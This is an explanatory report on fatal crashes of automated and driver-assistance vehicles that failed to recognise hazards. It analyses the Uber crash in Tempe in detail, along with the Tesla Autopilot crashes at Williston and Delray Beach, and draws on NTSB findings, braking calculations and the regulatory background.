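# Fatal crashes of automated vehicles that failed to recognise a situation, and the problem of specifying safe driving

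## How automated driving works, and which deaths count as failures of recognition

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on ran under a semitrailer crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road at night.

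In both cases, software controlled the car's speed and did not brake in time for the kind of obstacle that drivers avoid every day. The two systems had different functions, though people tend to call both cars self-driving. Autopilot is a driver assistance system that steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and stays responsible. Uber was testing an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within set conditions. An employee sat in the driver's seat as a backup. Most of the deaths discussed as self-driving car deaths involved driver assistance.

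### From the sensor to the brake

In one ordinary situation, a car with such a system is travelling at 25 metres per second (about 56 mph), 40 metres behind another car. The car ahead slows to 15 metres per second and stays at that speed.

An automated vehicle first has to sense its surroundings. A camera records colour and shape, including the brake lights of the car ahead, but does not measure distance directly. Radar sends out radio waves and calculates distance from the time the echo takes to return. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the closing speed, here 10 metres per second. Lidar times laser pulses instead, producing a cloud of points that traces the back of the car in three dimensions. Manufacturers combine these sensors differently, and Tesla relies on cameras (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*). At this stage the computer has only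 pixels, echoes or points, and has not yet identified a car in them.

Detection software then picks out the pixels or points that belong together and stand apart from the road, and outputs a box representing an object about two metres wide, 40 metres ahead, in the same lane. Tracking links the boxes from successive moments into a track of one object, which gives its speed and heading. Classification assigns the object to a category, in this case "vehicle", usually with a neural network trained on labelled examples. Path prediction uses the track and the category to estimate where the object will be over the next few seconds. The category matters because a vehicle will probably keep to its lane and a pedestrian may not.

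The planner compares the predicted path with the car's own and chooses a course and speed that keep the two apart. If a gap of 40 metres is closing at 10 metres per second, a collision is four seconds away. To lose 10 metres per second within 40 metres, the car must slow at 10² / (2 × 40) = 1.25 metres per second squared, which passengers barely notice. The planner sends that figure to the brake controller, which converts it into brake pressure.

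Now suppose the planner receives information about the object late. After a two-second delay, the gap is 20 metres and the car must brake twice as hard. After three and a half seconds, the gap is 5 metres and the car must brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is at or beyond the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. The planner's only information about the road comes from predicted paths, so any mistake made earlier in the chain also affects its plan.

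Some newer systems merge most of these steps into one neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking commands, so investigators may have no separate classification to look up after a crash. In their position paper *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), the German safety engineers Nolte, Salem and colleagues call the inner workings of large learned models "a factual black box for engineers".

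In this report, a failure of recognition means that the system did not estimate well enough, in time, which road users and objects were around the vehicle and how they would move. The failure can occur at any stage from sensing to path prediction. The term excludes mechanical faults, such as a worn brake, and bad plans based on correct estimates.

### What each kind of system promises

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 2 is driver assistance that handles steering and speed together. The driver must do everything else, including detecting hazards and failures in the automation itself, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by US crash investigators at the NTSB. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within its limits, and if something goes wrong it must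 bring the car to a safe state without human help.

Those limits are called the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, light and weather for which engineers designed the system. A robotaxi company might restrict its cars to certain streets of one city. A Level 2 system also has an ODD, but the manufacturer may leave the driver responsible for staying within it.

A Level 2 system can miss a truck entirely and still do everything its maker promised, because the driver is responsible for spotting trucks. According to the Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*, the investigators of the Williston crash concluded that Autopilot "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck" crossing its path. This was a failure of recognition, but whether it was also a malfunction depends on what one thinks the system should have been able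 to do.

Many cars with driver assistance also have automatic emergency braking (AEB), a separate function that brakes without the driver when its software calculates that a collision is imminent. Engineers have to set the threshold for braking carefully, because a car that brakes hard unnecessarily endangers people behind it. The Williston car had AEB, but NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) records that the system did not activate.

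Under the automotive standards, a system ought to avoid "unreasonable risk". ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but gives no number for it. Nolte and colleagues explain that the remaining risk must be acceptable by the moral and social standards of the day, so engineers can estimate the risk but cannot decide alone whether it is reasonable. Regulators use the same phrase. In 2024, a Tesla killed a motorcyclist, and its driver said he had been using Autopilot. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2024) that the government should treat the crash as evidence on whether Tesla had "effectively removed unreasonable risk" from the use of Autopilot.

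### Two agencies with different powers

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot compel anyone to adopt them. It does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, according to the NTSB. Its recommendations go to manufacturers and other parts of government. For example, after two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, the NTSB made recommendations to Ford, the Department of Transportation and the vehicle regulator.

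That regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It writes the safety standards for new vehicles, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall. Its Standing General Order also requires manufacturers to report certain crashes to it. NHTSA replies to the NTSB's recommendations and then decides whether to follow them. After the Williston report, it replied by letter five months later (NHTSA, 2018).

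The NTSB and NHTSA often investigate the same crash, the NTSB to find out why it happened and NHTSA to determine whether the vehicle model has a defect. In the Williston case, the NTSB learned of the circumstances only when NHTSA opened its defect investigation seven weeks after the crash.

NTSB reports give the fullest accounts of several of the deaths in the table below. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) covers Mountain View, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) covers Delray Beach, and the 2026 report on BlueCruise covers San Antonio and Philadelphia.

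| Date | Place | System | Level | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2016 | Williston, Florida | Tesla Autopilot | 2 | Semitrailer crossing the highway |
| 18 March 2018 | Tempe, Arizona | Uber test system | ADS under test, human operator aboard | Pedestrian walking a bicycle at night |
| 23 March 2018 | Mountain View, California | Tesla Autopilot | 2 | Crash attenuator (a cushion at the end of a barrier) |
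| 1 March 2019 | Delray Beach, Florida | Tesla Autopilot | 2 | Semitrailer crossing the highway |
| November 2023 | Rimrock, Arizona | Tesla Full Self-Driving | 2 | Pedestrian in low-sun glare |
| 24 February 2024 | San Antonio, Texas | Ford BlueCruise | 2 | Stationary car in the lane at night |
| 3 March 2024 | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania | Ford BlueCruise | 2 | Stationary cars in the lane at night |

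### What has to be established before a death counts

Far more deaths than these involved a driver-assistance system in some way. By June 2026 NHTSA had opened 46 special investigations of crashes in which Teslas were using driver assistance or self-driving technology, and more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). The news site Electrek, which compiles the crash reports that Tesla files with NHTSA, counts 4,669 since 2019, including 69 marked fatal, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*. Neither number measures failures of recognition. Classifying a death as one requires knowing that the system was on, that it did not recognise the hazard, and that recognition would have changed the outcome.

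It can be hard to tell even whether the system was on. Manufacturers must report a fatal crash if a Level 2 system was active at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, and a car at 65 mph covers more than half a mile in that time. A driver could switch off or override the system well before anything goes wrong, and the crash would still enter the database. The database is also incomplete. The NTSB found that manufacturers differ in how many crashes they report and in where they get their information, and that without a federal rule on what a car must record, investigators often cannot get crucial data.

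Finding out what the system recognised requires the car's internal logs, or at least a reconstruction. The last condition requires judging whether a system that recognised the hazard would have had room to act. Speed matters a lot here because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The Ford in Philadelphia was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so it needed about two and a half times the braking distance it would have needed at the speed limit.

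Two crashes from 2026 show why a death may not count as a failure of recognition. On the evening of 19 June, in Katy, near Houston, a Tesla Model 3 went straight on where a residential street ends and traffic must turn right. It crashed into a house and killed Martha Avila, aged 76, who was inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that he had been using the car's automation, and the first news stories led with his statement. The car looked as if it had failed to recognise the end of the road.

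NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account released on 15 July, reports that the car's data show the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Tesla had made the same claim about the accelerator within days of the crash. If that claim holds, the Katy crash does not meet the last condition, because what the software recognised hardly mattered once the driver had taken over the speed.

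Prosecutors charged the driver in the Katy crash with manslaughter on 1 July, but Covering Katy's *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash* stresses that investigators have documented evidence and not yet named a cause. Their final report is due 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, between mid-2027 and mid-2028, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*. For the rest of 2026, any explanation of the crash will rest on preliminary data.

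Hardly any data are public on the crash in Vineland, New Jersey. On the morning of 22 August 2026, a Tesla Model Y heading south on Route 55 ran off the left side of the road, crossed the grass median and hit a tree. It continued into the northbound lanes and struck an SUV, killing the SUV's driver, Phillip Eastman. The state police said the Tesla's driver lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) matches the crash to a report in which Tesla marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged".

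That is not conclusive, because under the 30-second rule the driver may already have taken over when the car left the road, as UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* notes in its summary of Lambert's findings. Tesla withheld its description of the crash, the software version and whether that stretch of road lay within the system's approved operating area, all as confidential business information. It did disclose a pre-crash speed of 37 mph, but that figure may come from before the car left its lane. As of mid-October 2026, the public record consisted of the police account and Tesla's filing, and nothing connected the two. Nobody outside the company and the investigation can say whether there was a hazard for the system to miss.

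Other redacted crash reports also leave the cause unclear. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped on freeways, one in Arizona and one in Florida, and other vehicles hit them. A driver died in each crash. Driver assistance had been on in both Teslas. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* gives two possible explanations. Either the software braked for an obstacle that did not exist, or the driver fell asleep or became ill and the system stopped the car as intended. The first would be a recognition failure, but one of detecting a false hazard rather than missing a real one.

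A death can meet all three conditions even if the software was not its only or main cause, so calling it a failure of recognition does not settle who was at fault. In the Williston crash, for example, the NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as causes.

### Two meanings of "rare"

Engineers and reporters often explain these crashes by saying that the situation was rare, but "rare" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A situation can be rare on the road, meaning that a driver meets it once in many years. Few drivers ever come upon an overturned truck like the one that lay across two lanes of Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida, on 31 May 2026. A Tesla whose driver assistance had been on within the previous 30 seconds ran into the truck's underside.

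A situation can also be rare in the sense that the designers' requirements, tests or software categories don't include it, even if it is common on the road. Trucks often turn left across American highways, cars break down in traffic lanes, and people cross roads away from crossings. Most of the cases in the table are of this kind.

The BlueCruise crashes show how much the two meanings can differ. The NTSB judged that the Fords' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary car approached at highway speed in the dark. Regulators have since included that scenario in a federal safety standard, although stationary cars had not become any more common.

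The remedy depends on whether a situation is rare on the road or common but missing from the plan. Developers can drive or simulate more miles in the hope of meeting a rare situation. Tesla, however, did not need more data to know that trucks cross highways. When a common situation like this is missing from the plan, more miles will help only if somebody reviews what the cars encounter and then either requires the system to handle the situation or keeps the system off roads where it occurs.

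Developers can miss a situation without being careless. Nolte and colleagues argue that developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet, whether they write the rules by hand or train a neural network. They conclude that a manufacturer must keep monitoring its cars after the sale, reopen its safety analysis when a design assumption turns out to be false, and in severe cases take the whole fleet off the road until it has a fix.

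## Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian detected but never classified as one

On 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she crossed a road in Tempe away from a crosswalk. Uber's test operators there regularly encountered people crossing this way. The company trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies, according to the final report on the crash, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software made no provision for people crossing away from crosswalks.

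The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own experimental ADS, with a lidar on the roof, eight radars and about ten cameras. At 9:58 p.m. it was heading north in the right-hand lane of Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Uber's fleet had driven this test route about 50,000 times. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg had left the median and was walking across the road from the car's left, pushing a bicycle. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on. Signs on the median prohibited crossing, although a brick pattern there looked like a footpath. The only Uber employee in the car, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

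### From detection to impact

Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the categories and predicted paths that the system assigned to her from then on.

The last column of the table below is this report's own calculation of the steady braking that would have stopped the car just short of her if it had begun at that moment. A car travelling at constant speed v, t seconds from impact, is v × t away, so the formula for the braking needed, v² / (2 × distance), becomes v / (2t).

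| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | 1.9 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | 2.4 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | 2.6 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | 2.6 to 3.7 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | 3.8 |
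| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | 6.5 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path | 8.0 |

The car slowed from 45 mph to 39 mph over this period because the software had planned a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

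Radar and lidar work in the dark, and the system tracked Herzberg until the car hit her, so the common summary that the AI failed to see the pedestrian is wrong if taken literally. The summary fits the recordings from the car's forward cameras better. Herzberg becomes visible in them only about two seconds before the impact, and Vasquez told investigators that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment*.

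The video makes the road look darker than it was. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same hour in the following days and found visibility considerably better than in the recording. In a police test four nights after the crash, an officer driving the same car could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

The software failed to recognise her in this report's sense, because it did not determine in time what she was or where she was going. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, none of its predictions put her in the car's path. Neither NTSB document explains what in the sensor data made a woman with a bicycle resemble a vehicle. The bicycle may have contributed to the error by changing her outline, but this is a guess.

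### Why the predicted paths were wrong

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a "goal" that depended on its category. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of travelling along that lane. When the software changed an object's category, it discarded the object's previous positions.

Each time the software changed Herzberg's category, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. By 3.9 seconds before the impact, it had classified her as a vehicle for 0.3 seconds, in which she had walked perhaps half a metre. From that short history and the goal it assumed for a vehicle, it predicted that she would travel up the left lane. A straight line through all her positions since the first detection would have led across the road and into the car's lane.

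The software assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other" and had no basis for guessing where they were heading, so it treated them as static and ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's path. This works well enough for a traffic cone, but for a person walking towards the lane it leaves out the movement that makes a collision likely.

The assumption also affected the car's last chance to steer. At 1.5 seconds before impact, with Herzberg classified as "other" and partly in the lane, the software planned to pass her on the right, the direction in which she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the software identified an emergency.

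The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it did not start by assuming they might cross. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the rule about goals never directly applied to her. The NTSB nevertheless lists the missing goal among the reasons for the wrong predictions, along with the misclassification and the discarded history.

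IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* went further and reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. One passage in the NTSB's account supports this by attributing the failure to classify the victim as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk. But the same document describes how the software predicted the paths of pedestrians it had classified away from crosswalks, which implies that it could classify them there.

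Each of these rules has a plausible reason. If a tracker has confused two objects, the old positions may belong to the wrong one. Treating unknown objects as static keeps a car from braking for every unidentified shape beside the road. But together the rules worked only if the classification stayed stable, and the software had no fallback for when it changed. The NTSB accepted that classifying objects is hard for any automated driving system, but said Uber should have expected such errors and added other layers of protection.

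### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate engineers call jerk). In an emergency, the software held back the planned braking for one second, or until the operator took control, while it checked the hazard again and calculated another path. Uber called this action suppression.

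IEEE Spectrum reported that the car alerted the operator at the start of this one-second period. According to the NTSB's final report, the car gave no alert then, and the log records the alarm at the end of the period.

Uber told the investigators that it had introduced action suppression because it feared that false alarms, in which the software detects a nonexistent hazard, would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, not counting Tempe. In 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind, and in eight another vehicle sideswiped it. The NTSB does not report how many of the rear-end crashes followed sudden braking, so these figures do not establish that Uber's fear was justified.

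The Uber vehicle hit something in only two of the 37 incidents. In one, it struck a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane. In the other, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. In two others, a passing pedestrian damaged a stationary test car. Since no Uber vehicle had hit a person, the crash record gave little warning of the Tempe crash.

After the one-second suppression ended, the software braked if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It did not use the maximum permitted braking just to make an impact less severe.

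The NTSB records no separate reason from Uber for this second rule. Uber probably had the same worry, because a falsely detected obstacle can appear suddenly and close to the car, just as a real one does when the software recognises it too late. Uber relied on the operator to distinguish real obstacles from false ones. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but it concluded that not braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

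The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It was available when a human was driving but switched off when Uber's system took control. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the Volvo's brake module had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them.

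Volvo later simulated what its AEB would have done, with 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and crossing angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulated AEB started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software identified the emergency.

In this test, the manufacturer assessed its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at or just above 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian function was designed to work. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support when it re-created the crash on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the Volvo systems "might have prevented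 or at least mitigated" the crash.

### What braking could still have achieved

The NTSB published the car's speeds but did not calculate the impact speeds that earlier braking would have produced. The estimates below of how much the failure to brake mattered are this report's own.

At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was 19.3 × 1.2 = 23.2 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of 19.3² / (2 × 23.2) = 8.0 m/s². Uber's limit was 7 m/s², so the software was not permitted to brake hard enough to stop in time.

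The limit came from Uber's settings, not the tyres. The police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road. At that rate, it would have stopped in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force instantly, but real brakes take time to do so.

If the software had instead braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, the impact speed would have been √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 23.2), or about 7 metres per second (16 mph).

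The jerk limit makes a large difference to this result. If braking builds up at 5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the car had. After t seconds, the car has lost 2.5t² metres per second of speed and covered 19.3t − 0.83t³ metres. It reaches the point of impact after about 1.3 seconds, when it has slowed by only about 4 metres per second, to 34 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that setting, the brakes would reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds and the impact speed would be about 22 mph.

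| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed | Kinetic energy compared with the actual impact |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph (recorded) | 100% |
| Build-up at 5 m/s³ | 34 mph | About three quarters |
| Build-up at 20 m/s³, to a maximum of 7 m/s² | 22 mph | About a third |
| 7 m/s² at once | 16 mph | About a sixth |

These estimates simplify the situation in several ways:

- They use a constant speed to calculate the distance. The car was in fact slowing for its turn, which puts it closer to 22 metres away and raises each estimate by one or two mph.
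- They start from zero braking, although the car was already slowing slightly, and they leave out any delay in the brakes themselves.
- They assume that Uber kept the 7 m/s² maximum when it raised the jerk limit.
- They assume that the car hits Herzberg at the same point. She was still walking, and a car that braked at 7 m/s² at once would have arrived about half a second later. At walking pace she would have moved most of a metre further, so the car might have missed her. The NTSB describes the same effect in the collisions that Volvo's simulated AEB avoided.

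Even if Uber had removed the one second of action suppression, the car would therefore still have hit Herzberg at about 34 mph with the 5 m/s³ limit in place. The car could have braked much harder at that point, but the software's limits prevented it.

The wrong predictions mattered more. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the software predicted that the pedestrian would travel up the next lane, the car could have stopped in time by braking at 2.6 m/s². That was well within the limits, and the software would not have needed to treat the situation as an emergency.

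### What Uber changed in the software

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a speed limit of 25 mph. By then it had changed each of the rules that contributed to the crash. The software now kept an object's previous positions when its category changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression, and the car would brake in an emergency even if braking could only make the impact less severe.

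Volvo's AEB now stayed on while Uber's system was driving. Within nine months, Uber had resolved both obstacles to running the two systems together by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system had priority over the brakes.

When the NTSB asked for an assessment, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It said the software predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the collision.

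The company ran this test itself, on a crash whose details its engineers already knew. The new version also contained other changes, so the result does not show which change helped. The test is good evidence that this crash was avoidable with the sensors the car had, but much weaker evidence of how the software would handle a different pedestrian.

Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph. At 45 mph a car needs more than three times the distance to stop, so its software has to react to objects much further away, where errors may be more common.

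### The operator and the company

Vasquez's job was to watch the road with her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake pedal. Video from inside the car shows that she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet used to log test events, but it recorded no interaction at the time.

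The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. The car came out of a curve 243 feet from the point of impact, 3.9 seconds before the crash. The agency estimated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped the car in time. This estimate looks cautious, because the NTSB seems to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time available, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time without braking. Based on the distances in the report, the operator had a little over 2.5 seconds to start braking.

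Vasquez was alone in the car because Uber had stopped using two-person crews in autumn 2017, about five months earlier. Before that, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. When Uber introduced the tablet, it combined the two jobs, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The change left only one person to watch the road and gave that person a reason to look away occasionally.

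Uber prohibited phone use and had a camera pointed at every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after somebody reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and it dismissed nine of them. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

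Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in the field. Uber's policy required drug tests before employment and after a crash, but Vasquez never took one.

After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department, put two people back in each car and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It later published a framework for arguing that its vehicles were safe.

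Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing automated cars with a person inside. The governor set up an oversight committee in 2015, but it met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum. One representative told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety".

Federal oversight was also voluntary. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. By the time of the final report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments mandatory and review them, and that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators.

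### Probable cause and prosecution

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her personal phone distracted her visually throughout the trip. It named three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture":

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
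- a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing automation complacency, the loss of vigilance in people who supervise a machine that rarely fails.

It cited as further factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. Herzberg's blood contained a high level of methamphetamine.

The report's findings include the discarded tracking history and the braking rules, but the statement of probable cause covers them only indirectly, through Uber's risk assessment. The NTSB reasoned that an experimental system is bound to make mistakes, so safety during testing depends on the safeguards around it. On that view, it makes sense to put the operator first, because she was the main safeguard and could probably have prevented the crash.

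But the same report describes humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Uber had removed or weakened the other safeguards and left the monitoring to one person, who was likely to do it badly. The ranking of causes explains why nobody intervened, but it explains little about why the car needed someone to. An engineer trying to prevent another crash would learn more from the software log. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", and he accused both Uber's management and the operator of complacency.

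Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. The charge carried a minimum of one year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within about two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms, according to Gazeta's *Uber fecha acordo com família de mulher morta por seu carro autônomo*.

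## Trailers across the road: Williston 2016 and Delray Beach 2019

In two fatal crashes in Florida, nearly three years apart, a Tesla on Autopilot drove at highway speed into the side of a semitrailer that was crossing the road. Neither car braked or warned its driver, who was supposed to be supervising the system. There is no sign that Autopilot treated either trailer as a hazard, whereas Uber's software tracked Elaine Herzberg for more than five seconds but misjudged where she was going.

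### Williston, 7 May 2016

Joshua Brown, 40, was travelling east in a 2015 Model S on US Highway 27A, a four-lane road with a median. It was 4:36 on a clear, dry Saturday afternoon, with the sun high and behind him. An oncoming truck turned left across his lanes towards a side road. Just under two minutes earlier, Brown had set his cruise speed to 74 mph, 9 mph above the limit. The NTSB found no steering, braking or other input from him after that.

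The car hit the right side of the trailer and passed underneath, losing its roof. The airbags did not deploy until the car struck a utility pole 8.4 seconds later, probably because the trailer had barely slowed it.

The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of the regulator's defect investigation, estimates that Brown could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds.

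Autopilot's cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, but none in the last 95 seconds. The car's log contains no record of the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both switched on. The only camera images on the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event, so nobody can check what the camera recorded as the truck turned.

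### Delray Beach, 1 March 2019

At 6:17 a.m., a 50-year-old man was driving a 2018 Model 3 south on US 441, his usual route to work. The car was travelling at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. It was 27 minutes before sunrise, with some light in the sky but no street lights near the junction. A truck came out of a farm's driveway on the right, slowed at the stop sign without stopping, and crossed in front of the car at about 11 mph.

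The driver had switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and automated steering 9.9 seconds before it. The car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint, lost its roof and coasted for another 1,680 feet. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action.

Trucks were common at that spot. Security staff at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles went in or out every day.

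### How early the car had to recognise the truck

At 69 mph (30.8 metres per second), a car braking at 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set for its test car, needs 30.8² / (2 × 7) = 68 metres to stop. Without braking, it covers that distance in 2.2 seconds. The system had to recognise the truck and start braking at least that long before the impact, and slightly earlier in practice because brakes take time to build up force. If braking had begun one second before the impact, the car would still have hit the trailer at about 51 mph.

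| | Williston | Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Afternoon, sun behind the car | Before dawn, no street lights |
| Speed of the car | 74 mph | 69 mph |
| Distance to stop at 7 m/s² | 78 m | 68 m |
| Latest moment to start braking | 2.4 s before impact | 2.2 s before impact |
| Time available | Truck visible for at least 7 s | Truck began to cross less than about 4 s before impact |

At Delray Beach the last moment for braking came early in the truck's crossing. Given the length of the truck and the point of impact, about 13 metres of it had already passed in front of the Tesla when they collided. At 11 mph that takes about 2.7 seconds. The front of the truck therefore entered the car's path only about half a second before the last chance to stop. (If the truck was still gaining speed, it entered somewhat earlier.)

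At Delray Beach, a system that waited until the truck was in its lane would have had almost no time to react. The system needed to track the truck while it was still beside the lane and predict that it would keep going. At Williston, the car had much more time. Braking at 2.4 m/s² from seven seconds before the impact would have been enough to stop before reaching the truck.

### A braking system built for the backs of vehicles

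AEB of that generation was designed for rear-end collisions. A research project that NHTSA sponsored from 2007 had confirmed that systems using radar, cameras or both could prevent or soften such crashes. The project also developed a test in which a vehicle crossed at right angles, but no system responded reliably and the engineers did not validate the test. Their 2011 report states that the target was "usually recognized very late or not at all prior to impact" and warns that tuning AEB for crossing traffic could increase false alarms.

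Five years later, little had changed. After the Williston crash, NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers about their automatic emergency braking (AEB), and none said it was designed to brake for crossing vehicles. In the agency's track tests, a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 avoided most of the rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path.

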